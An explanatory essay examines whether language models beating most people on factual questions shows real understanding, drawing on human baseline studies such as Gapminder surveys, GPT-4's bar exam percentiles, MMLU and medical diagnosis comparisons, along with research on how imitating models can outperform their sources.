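# Why a language model can beat most people on factual questions without understanding the world better than they do

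## What does the argument say?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models now do better than most people on factual questions, meaning questions with a short, settled answer that anyone could look up, such as the capital of a country or the author of a novel. According to a common argument, this is weak evidence that the models understand the world better than most people do, because the average person answers such questions poorly and the models have read more.

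This reply has no standard source. It appears in blog posts and in the caveats of research papers, usually in a sentence or two, and the people who make it do not always mean the same thing.

### How models learn and how people test them

Training starts with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it can change, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Training stored that fact in the weights because it makes text easier to predict; nobody entered it by hand.

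Earlier language software mostly learned one task, such as translation, from examples that people had labelled by hand. Training a model to predict text needs no such labels, so developers could use huge amounts of text from the internet. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the resulting models surprised researchers by handling a vast range of tasks.

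Later training turns the predictor into something that answers questions helpfully. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on human ratings of its output. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, emphasises that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model. Products often add a search tool too, which can greatly improve factual scores. Lin cites a test in which retrieved documents raised the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 32.6 to 49 per cent. In such cases, the model's advantage over people comes partly from looking things up, not only from having read more.

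A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of four-option exam questions from dozens of subjects, and many of the questions require recalling facts, according to Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin*. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. In a pub quiz, the question sheet is the benchmark and the other tables' scores are the baseline.

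Whether a language model beats most people depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the model, then reporting the percentage of them the model outperforms. Under that scheme, a model is "better than most people" if it scores above the sample's median. The paper also says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people, so many claims that models beat humans depend on who happened to take the test.

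### Knowing a fact and understanding it

Understanding here means being able to apply what you know to new cases, draw its consequences, explain it and notice what contradicts it. A person can know that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius without being able to do these things. But if they hear that pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and work out that water must boil at a lower temperature where the air is thinner, they understand something about boiling.

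Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) describe two main families of views in *Machine understanding*. On ability-based views, understanding something is just performing well with it, including in unfamiliar cases. On model-based views, understanding depends on what the system has inside, for instance a world model, which is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or behaves.

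The best illustration of the argument is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which affected the measurements. A scientist who equates understanding with test performance would say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while one who cares about internal structure would pick EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based view can also favor EQUATION if the test includes a time missing from the table, since LOOK-UP then has no answer.

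### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Large language models outscore most people on factual questions.
2. Most people answer such questions badly.
3. A system that has read widely would outscore them whether or not it understood what it had read.
4. So the score does not show that the model understands the world better than they do.

The evidence for step 1 is good but patchier than one might expect. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests what people know about global development, asked a range of chatbots 365 three-option questions, each in 108 different wordings. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes the procedure. The chatbots of early 2025 far outperformed people, according to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB. But Gapminder had picked questions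 that people generally get wrong, which widens the gap. In a Japanese quiz competition, systems built on language models scored above 90%, well above human performance, according to *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025).

The largest test of this kind uses clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on all 529,939 clues in a dataset covering 41 seasons, and it got 67% right. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, got 96% of a random sample of 300. Noever and McKee did not test people on the same clues, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether models beat most people. Still, IBM's Watson, the program that defeated two champions of the show in 2011, answered 75.4% of the clues in its match, and the average viewer seems very unlikely to get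 near 96%.

Step 2 is a claim about people, and surveys give it some support. In Gapminder's 2017 study, only 10% of respondents beat random guessing. If wide reading really would produce the model's score without understanding, the conclusion follows however well or badly people do. The low human scores make that claim about wide reading more believable, because reading alone could plausibly be enough to beat them.

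So step 3 carries most of the weight. The *Jeopardy!* results fit it fairly well. Qwen did best on science and place-name clues (88% and 87%), where the answer is a fact that appears in many texts, and worst by type on wordplay (58%), where a player has to work on the letters and sounds of the clue itself. The show's dollar values, which track difficulty for people, barely predicted the model's accuracy. Noever and McKee put more weight on clues from 2025 onwards, after Qwen's training data ended. Qwen still got 65% of those right, and they conclude that it was not just repeating clues it had seen. That seems correct about the clues. But a new clue about ancient history asks for an old fact, one that was in the training text many times over, so a wide reader with no grasp of history could do just as well. (Claude's 95% on the same recent seasons says less, because the cutoff date was Qwen's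 and Claude is a newer model.)

*Jeopardy!* clues, however, are phrased so indirectly that Watson's engineers had to build special machinery to work out what was being asked. A current model handles such phrasing routinely, so it must do something like understanding the question, even if its answer is no evidence that it understands history or chemistry. Qwen's 9-gigabyte file is also roughly 8,000 times smaller than the text that produced it, so the model can't be a plain table like LOOK-UP, and "has read widely" must mean more than "has kept a copy".

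The logic of step 3 is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let the odds be the chance that the model understands divided by the chance that it does not. Then:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score if it understands) ÷ P(score if it does not)

If a system that has read widely would get the score with or without understanding, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1, so the score doesn't change the odds that the system understands. If instead a system with understanding would reach the score 95 times in 100 and one without it 50 times in 100, to use invented numbers, the ratio would be 1.9 and the score would be modest evidence of understanding. The strongest form of the argument needs a ratio of 1 or very close to it, so it isn't enough to say that reading helps a lot.

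### Two readings that people run together

The steps above can be called the low-baseline reading, in which beating people shows little because people score badly. In another version, the averaging reading, a model reproduces the average of what people say, so it cannot know more than the crowd does. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at the Wharton School, reasoned similarly in *Who believes more myths about humans*. Before testing ChatGPT on popular myths about psychology, he expected it to do poorly because "it draws from common knowledge".

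The two readings lead to different predictions. Suppose a question has three options, and 20% of people choose the right answer while 60% choose the same wrong one. A model that repeated the most common answer would get this question wrong, and over many such questions it would do worse than the people it copied. The averaging reading therefore can't explain why models beat people on questions where people make systematic errors, meaning mistakes in the same direction. It can explain this when the errors are random and cancel out. If 30% of people know the answer and the other 70% spread their guesses evenly over ten wrong ones, the most common answer is correct, and a model that repeats it beats 70% of the people.

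Lin treats "average of the internet" as a plain misconception. A pretrained model learns which continuations are likely in a given context, and the likely continuation of an encyclopedia entry differs from that of a forum thread. The model stores no single average answer. Later training and the prompt make some of those continuations more likely than others.

### Two conclusions of different strength

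People draw two conclusions from the argument, a weaker one that the score is not evidence of understanding and a stronger one that the model does not understand. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), the researchers drew only the weaker one. They copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet and had graders mark it blind alongside the papers of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40. Because the questions resembled exams and solved homework available online, the researchers wrote that it would be "inadequate to conclude" from the experiment that ChatGPT understood any computer science.

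A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so someone who already thought it quite likely that the model understands may continue to think so. Concluding that the model does not understand requires a premise beyond these steps.

In the 2021 Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a few words changes what a pronoun refers to. Models had reached about 97% on one set, roughly the human level. Mitchell pointed out that a model could work out what "it" refers to in "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" merely because sports cars and speed occur together in text. This supports the modest conclusion that a high score doesn't prove understanding. She then openly added the premise that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain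 such an understanding", meaning an understanding of the world. The strong conclusion, that the model lacks this understanding, needs that premise or a similar one, which test scores cannot establish.

Keller and Eisenmann reject two other premises used to argue that language models don't understand. The first is that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing. They answer that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are also simple, yet they led to territory and social bonds. The second is that understanding is all or nothing, so failure on some task proves its absence. They answer that understanding comes in degrees, even among people. These replies seem right, but they show only that the two arguments fail, not that models understand. Keller and Eisenmann themselves say only that it is premature to dismiss the possibility.

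The argument also depends on how understanding is defined. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing itself and supports reliable prediction. By that standard, current systems often do understand, though they generally fall short of the scientific ideal. Even the modest conclusion depends on a definition, because a high score is at least partly relevant for anyone who thinks that answering such questions correctly is part of understanding.

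### An early relative: "Better Babblers"

In 2017, before ChatGPT existed, the economist Robin Hanson made much of the same argument in a short essay, *Better Babblers*. He describes writing as knowledge of how words correlate. Low-order correlations are simple patterns, such as which word tends to follow another word or a pair of words. Very high-order correlations reflect "deep" structures of concepts that do not reduce well to such patterns. After eighteen years of grading, Hanson thought the median student mostly learns the low-order kind: which words to use, which go together, and which combinations sound pleasant. He wrote that most students get an exam question wrong when it has a deep answer that differs from the one these associations suggest. He called talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling", and he expected machines to get slowly better at it.

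If Hanson is right about students, a machine can match the median student without understanding more than that student does, so an equal grade isn't evidence that the machine understands deeply, or that it understands less than the student. Hanson's evidence is his own experience of marking, and he was writing about essays and exams in a taught subject. Plain factual questions are even easier for a babbler, because the correlation between "Paris" and "capital of France" is very low-order, except when the familiar association is false.

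The essay also points to a better test, which is to ask questions where the deep answer and the associative guess differ. A machine that got those right while most students failed would no longer fit Hanson's description of a babbler. Early attempts with economics exams gave erratic results. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT 31 out of 100 and called it a fine imitation of "a very weak GMU econ student". Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester then set GPT-4 nine questions from his own finals, and it scored 4 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*). The spread shows how much the result depends on which questions the examiner picks, though these were the models of 2022 and 2023, and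 far stronger ones have replaced them.

Judging the argument requires answering six questions. How badly do people really score? Do models repeat common human mistakes? How could a system hold many facts without connecting them? Does a good score mean the same thing in a model as in a person? Do models do things that wide reading would not explain? How well do the people they outscore understand the world?

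## How low are the human scores that models beat?

Some human scores are lower than chance. On the survey that people often cite as proof of public ignorance, random guessing would typically have beaten most respondents, so a model could beat them without knowing anything. On other tests, people do fairly well, or do badly only because the questions covered subjects they had never studied. Low human scores therefore explain the models' lead much better on some tests than on others.

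### Worse than guessing

For its 2017 Misconception Study, Gapminder hired the polling companies Ipsos MORI and Novus to ask about 12,000 adults in online panels across 14 rich countries twelve questions. Each question had three options, so blind guessing would give four right answers on average, but people averaged 2.2. Only 10% did better than guessing, and 15% got all twelve wrong.

If everyone had guessed at random, about 0.8% of people, or (2/3)¹², would have missed all twelve three-option questions, and about 37% would have got five or more right. In fact, nearly twenty times as many people missed every question, and only about a quarter as many got five or more right.

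Ignorance alone can't do this. Someone who knows nothing about a topic, and has no leaning either way, still gets a third of such questions right. To score below a third, people must lean towards particular wrong answers, which is systematic error. A little algebra gives its minimum size. Suppose a share k of the answers came from knowledge, a share g from blind guesses, and the remaining share m from a mistaken belief or hunch. Then:

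k + g/3 = 2.2/12 ≈ 0.18, and k + g + m = 1

The share of guesses, g, is largest if nobody knew anything. In that case g is 0.55 and m is 0.45, so at least 45% of the answers came from people leaning the wrong way. If anyone did know something, that share was higher.

The share of answers produced by a mistaken leaning can be far higher on single questions. One of the twelve questions asks whether 20%, 40% or 60% of girls finish primary school in the world's low-income countries. The answer is 60% (the actual figure for 2018 was 65.4%), but only 7% of people chose it, according to Gapminder's *In all low-income countries across the world today*. Swedes did best, at 11%. By the same algebra, a mistaken leaning produced at least 79% of these answers. Gapminder suggests that the question makes people think of countries such as Afghanistan and South Sudan, where fewer than 20% of girls finish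 primary school but only 2% of the world's girls live. The algebra can't distinguish a firm belief from a vague impression left by the news, and many of the 93% may have held their answer loosely.

Random guessing would beat most people on this test, so outscoring them isn't evidence that a model understands the world, or even that it knows the facts. The model's absolute score can be evidence. Random guessing gets ten or more of the twelve questions right only about once in 1,800 attempts, so a score that high needs another explanation, whether the model has read the relevant facts or understands the subject. This would be just as true if people had averaged eleven.

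The survey also had a thirteenth question, about what climate experts forecast, which Gapminder left out of the results because 87% of people got it right. Putting it back raises the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing. The rule behind the omission, dropping questions that most people get right, matters more. If people average 60% on a pool of 100 questions, with scores on single questions running from 5% to 95%, a tester who keeps only the dozen with the lowest scores will report that the public does worse than guessing. That is a sensible way to find misconceptions, which is Gapminder's purpose, but the resulting average does not measure how much people know about the world in general.

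### Basic science, effort and pay

People do better on plain questions about science. When Gallup asked 1,016 Americans in 1999 whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun around the Earth, nearly four fifths answered correctly, 18% got it wrong and 3% said they didn't know. Since most people get this question right, a model can beat most people only over many such questions, because each person gets different ones wrong.

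Some of those correct answers were probably lucky. If the 18% who were wrong had all been guessing between two options, roughly another 18% guessed right, and only about 61% really know the answer. The US National Science Board reported 27% wrong on the same point, which by this method leaves 46% who know. But the method assumes that every wrong answer is a guess, and on other questions that assumption gives impossible results. Only 45% of Americans correctly rejected the statement that lasers work by focusing sound waves. If the other 55% had all guessed, the share who know would be minus 10%. Some of the 55% may have said they didn't know, and others probably recognised "lasers work by focusing" as true and agreed before they got to the sound waves.

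People who answer surveys also have little reason to try hard. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia tested how much this matters with a representative survey of more than 1,200 Americans. They asked one group political knowledge questions in the usual way, paid another group for correct answers, and gave others more time. These changes raised the number of correct answers by between 11 and 24%. So ordinary surveys understate what people can manage, but not by enough to explain the worst results. Raising Gapminder's 2.2 by 24% gives 2.7, still well short of four. Even 2.7 may be too high, since the effort that helps people recall a half-remembered fact may not help those who feel sure of a wrong answer.

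Researchers who build benchmarks have sometimes paid their human participants badly. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two families of language tests on which systems had overtaken people. On one reading task, participants earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the low pay could partly explain the large gap between people and systems on that task, which is plausible, although they did not test it. On another task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set used to test the systems.

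They also found that tasks measured human performance differently, which can matter more than how much the people were paid. Some baselines average individual scores, while others take a majority vote on each question. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of two-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%, but the majority is right about 94% of the time. A model that scores 88% on these questions beats the average but not the majority vote, though both baselines come from the same answers. If people tend to make the same mistakes, voting helps much less, because the majority makes them too.

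This matters because people rely on the comparison. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for testing teams of people and AI together, note that machine learning researchers by convention treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The choice of people to compare a model with can affect the result more than their pay or effort. In the best-known case, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test that would-be lawyers sit in many American states, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4's reported total was 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

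OpenAI's technical report cited no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The legal scholar Eric Martínez showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that charts for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam place the score near the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez then compared the same score with other groups.

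| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its rank falls from near the top to slightly below the middle because it is compared with different people.

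The figures in the last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full spread of first-timers' scores. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* sets out the method. Martínez took the official average for first-timers on the multiple-choice half (143.8), doubled it to get an average for the whole exam, worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York, and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. Removing everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, gives the comparison with people who passed. The drop at this last step is mostly arithmetic. In round numbers, suppose that 62 of every 100 first-timers score below GPT-4 and that 30 of those 62 fail. Take away the failures, and 32 people out of the remaining 70 are below GPT-4, which is 46%. (The abstract puts this figure at about the 48th percentile and the results section at about the 45th, a difference that hardly matters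 given the assumptions.)

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the marking of the essays, which did not follow the official procedure. If the marks were too generous, even the 15th percentile is too high. On the marks as given, GPT-4 ranked far higher among new lawyers on multiple choice than on essays. Martínez adds that people take the exam closed-book, while a model trained on that much text can in effect take it open-book. That is close to the "has read more" part of the argument, and it fits the pattern in the table, since wide reading should help most when the right answer is among the options.

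The right row to use depends on the claim. Almost nobody outside the legal profession could pass a bar exam, so GPT-4 surely beat most people at law in 2023, which is consistent with the table. But someone who says that the model "understands law better than most people" usually wants to suggest a comparison with lawyers, and GPT-4's score was middling among those who had just qualified.

Gor, Zhou and colleagues made a similar check of general knowledge in *Do great minds think alike?*, which compared about 30 systems, including GPT-4, with practised players of quizbowl, a game whose clues run from obscure to easy. The players were five individuals who had each answered at least 1,500 questions, and groups of up to 15 whose answers were combined by vote. The largest models made fewer errors than these players on questions about a specific historical or geographical fact. Some of the players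 did better when a clue described its answer in a roundabout way or called for scientific reasoning. This suggests that the models of 2023 owed their lead over good players to questions that wide reading helps with, though it is poor evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

### Beating everyone without beating any specialist

A model can also beat people who are well paid, carefully selected and trying hard, if the test covers more subjects than any one person has studied.

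MMLU is the standard example. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. They found that workers with no special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, got 34.5%. They estimated that experts would get about 89.8%.

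The lay figure, 34.5%, is very low. Blind guessing gives 25%, and if people know a share x of the answers and guess the rest, then x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.345, which makes x about 13%. Knowing slightly more than one answer in eight and guessing the rest was enough to beat this baseline. The expert figure is an estimate. Where possible, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile of the source exam (around 87% for the US medical licensing exam), and otherwise they made an educated guess. The result describes a hypothetical team of 57 excellent candidates who each answer only the questions in their own subject.

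No single person is that team. Take a specialist who scores 90% in one subject and 35%, about the lay level, in the other 56. If every subject counts equally, the specialist's average is:

(1 × 90 + 56 × 35) ÷ 57 = 2,050 ÷ 57 ≈ 36%

A model that scores 60% in every subject beats this person by 24 points overall, and it beats the specialists in the other 56 subjects by the same margin. But it loses to each specialist by 30 points in the specialist's own subject. A headline writer could accurately report either result.

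GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, averaged 43.9%, comfortably above the lay workers but below the estimated expert level in all 57 subjects. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is barely better than guessing. The imaginary specialist would need 90% in about nine subjects to match its average. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), averaged 67.6%, nearly twice the lay score and more than forecasters had expected for the middle of 2023. The specialist would need 90% in about 34 subjects to match that, yet Chinchilla itself scored above 90% in only four: international law, sociology, US foreign policy, and high-school government and politics.

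Real people's knowledge is less lopsided than that of the specialist in the example. Several of the 57 subjects are medical, so a doctor would score higher than 36%. The effect is smaller but still there, because hardly any doctor has also studied econometrics and international law to exam standard.

When people reply that the model has simply read more, most of them probably mean that it has read more widely. Nobody has time to read up on 57 subjects, and a system that had done so superficially could win on average with a thin grasp of each, which would be weak evidence of understanding. But this explanation only fits a model that is mediocre in each subject, and models did not stay that way. OpenAI reported a score above 90% for its o1 model in 2024, higher than the estimate for the imaginary team of specialists. A model that averaged 90% with only 60% in five subjects would need about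 93% in the other 52. At that level it also beats most of the specialists, at least on multiple-choice exam questions. Reading might still explain the score if it is deep as well as wide, but low human scores no longer help explain it.

### Harder tests in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects, is one of the tests that took over from MMLU. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model got 8% of the full set right. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The early figure needs the same caution as the human scores in Gapminder's survey, because the organisers tested each proposed question on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed, so the first scores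 were low partly by design.

Phan and colleagues published scores for models but not for people, so there is no human baseline to compare with the 74.2%. As a rough estimate, if the questions were split equally among a hundred subjects, a specialist who answered everything in one subject and nothing elsewhere would score 1%. A current model must therefore beat any individual by a wide margin. The experts who wrote the questions would together score close to 100%, apart from mistakes in the answer key, so the model still falls short of them as a group. A more informative comparison would be a chemist's score on chemistry questions written by other chemists, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

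*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should state who the people were, how it recruited them, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what conditions they worked under. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three developers followed some of the recommendations, but many details appeared in one report and not in another.

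Medicine has the most discussed human baseline of the year. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), described the test. The player, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the second model makes up a plausible result, because in early trials players had inferred from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track.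 The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for being difficult and instructive.

MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right, while physicians with reference materials got 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

The physicians worked under conditions very different from normal practice. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 of them in the United States and Britain, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked alone, through a text chat, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They could not look anything up, because the cases are published online and a search might have found the answer. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI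 vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to the textbooks and colleagues that doctors rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions.

The *Science* version answers part of that objection. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without references got 22% and that those with textbooks and web search got the 36%. That is a large gain, but it closes less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between 22% and 83%. If any of the physicians found a published case, the true effect of references is smaller. So a lack of references was not the main reason for the low human score. This is some evidence against the idea that the model wins only because it has read more, though looking things up for a few minutes is a poor substitute for having already read them.

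The breadth of the cases explains more. Specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and neither took part in the comparison. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range, and ask whether the fair comparison is with a single physician or a whole hospital team. As with MMLU, a higher overall score doesn't show that the model beats specialists in their own fields. A cardiologist might well beat MAI-DxO on the heart cases, and the study can't rule that out.

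The system's 33-point lead on the emergency cases is harder to explain away, because those cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. But a doctor in a real emergency department can see and touch the patient, so the setting is still artificial. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. The kind of case matters too. Adam Rodman, a researcher in another comparison with doctors, told NPR (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

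The underlying language models seem to account for most of the performance. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. The panel added only about four points on those cases and almost nothing on the emergency cases. With GPT-5.5, though, the panel raised the score on the hard cases from 72% to nearly 87%, so how a system uses a model can matter a lot.

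In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working with a plain prompt, pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of simulated costs. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something on the ward, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

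## Do models repeat the average human answer?

Models mostly don't repeat the average human answer. Since the early days of ChatGPT, chatbots have done well even on questions where most people give the same wrong answer. They do repeat some popular errors, especially ones also made by people who write about the subject.

### Why predicting text differs from polling people

A poll counts each person once. The text that models learn from represents people in proportion to how much they write, and people who know about a subject usually write more about it. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 know the answer to a question and the other 900 all make the same mistake. A poll would find 10% right. But if each of the 100 writes twenty passages on the subject and each of the 900 writes one, 2,000 of the town's 2,900 passages are correct, or 69%. The weighting can also favor wrong answers,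 since believers in a conspiracy theory may well write more about it than the historians who think it is nonsense.

A model's prediction also depends on the kind of text it is continuing. The likely continuation of "An old superstition holds that breaking a mirror brings" is "seven years of bad luck", while the likely continuation of "When the mirror hit the stone floor, the glass" is something like "shattered". A model can make both predictions well without estimating what the average person believes about mirrors.

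The model's probabilities then have to become a single answer. No mean of "Paris" and "Lyon" exists, so the software picks one of them, and a setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how. At τ = 1 it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. At lower settings it favours the likeliest answer more strongly. The usual formula is:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a temperature of τ = 0.1 raises the first to about 90%. As τ approaches zero, the model gives the first answer every time, even though the other two originally had a combined probability of 60%.

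Later training moves the model further from the average human answer by making correct answers more likely, even where the original training text contained both right and wrong ones. This works less well when the people rating the answers hold a mistaken belief, since they may reward answers that repeat it.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The idea that models repeat the average human answer rests on the intuition that a copy can't be better than the original. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is true. They call it transcendence when a model scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

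Suppose k experts answer questions, each equally often. A perfect imitator learns the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If the model draws its answers at random from f̄, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. So the intuition is correct for a model at τ = 1 whose sources all write equally often about everything.

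It fails once the model picks the likeliest answer. In the simplest case there is just one expert, who knows every answer but sometimes responds at random:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y|x)

Here f* is a perfect expert, |Y| is the number of possible answers and ρ is the share of questions on which the real expert answers at random. With four options and ρ = 0.6, the expert gives the correct answer 0.15 + 0.40 = 55% of the time and each wrong answer 15% of the time. An imitator trained only on this expert's answers also scores 55% if it samples answers at the same rates, but 100% if it always picks the most likely one. Given enough data to identify the most likely answer, this strategy scores 100% for any ρ below 1, because the probability that the expert gives the correct answer is 1 − ρ higher than the probability of each wrong one.

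This counts against the averaging reading and supports the low-baseline reading. The imitator has no knowledge that its teacher lacked. It does better because it doesn't repeat the teacher's random mistakes, so outperforming every one of its sources is not in itself evidence that a model understands more than they do.

With many experts, picking the likeliest answer amounts to a majority vote. Take 101 people who each answer a two-option question correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is right with probability:

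P = Σ C(101, n) pⁿ (1 − p)^(101 − n), summed from n = 51 to 101

where C(101, n) is the number of ways to choose which n people are right. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Voting therefore magnifies whichever way the crowd leans. But if all 101 took their answer from the same newspaper, they would amount to one voter, and the majority would be right 60% of the time.

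On questions with many possible answers, the correct answer can be the most common one even if far fewer than half of people give it, because the mistakes are spread across many wrong answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places that the model could not have seen before. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, such as the wrong country or occupation. Then they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs expressing these experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right when it picked the likeliest answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1 (τ = 1), its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

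Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games between players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text and never saw a board or the rules. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose the most likely move. In standard rating systems, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 95% against them. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. If each of them blunders differently, the most common move in such a position is often sound.

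A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues link this to less variety in the second model's training data. Mistakes don't cancel out when the players all make the same ones.

### When most people are wrong in the same way

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct misconceptions that non-experts often share. They also describe how a model can learn mainly from people who know a subject, because those are the people who write about it.

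For two experts, a and b, they prove that a model can beat both only if this quantity is positive on average over the test questions:

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

The first bracket is how much better a does than b on a question. The second is how much more likely the training text on that question is to come from a than from b. So the source that does better on a question must tend to be the one that writes about it.

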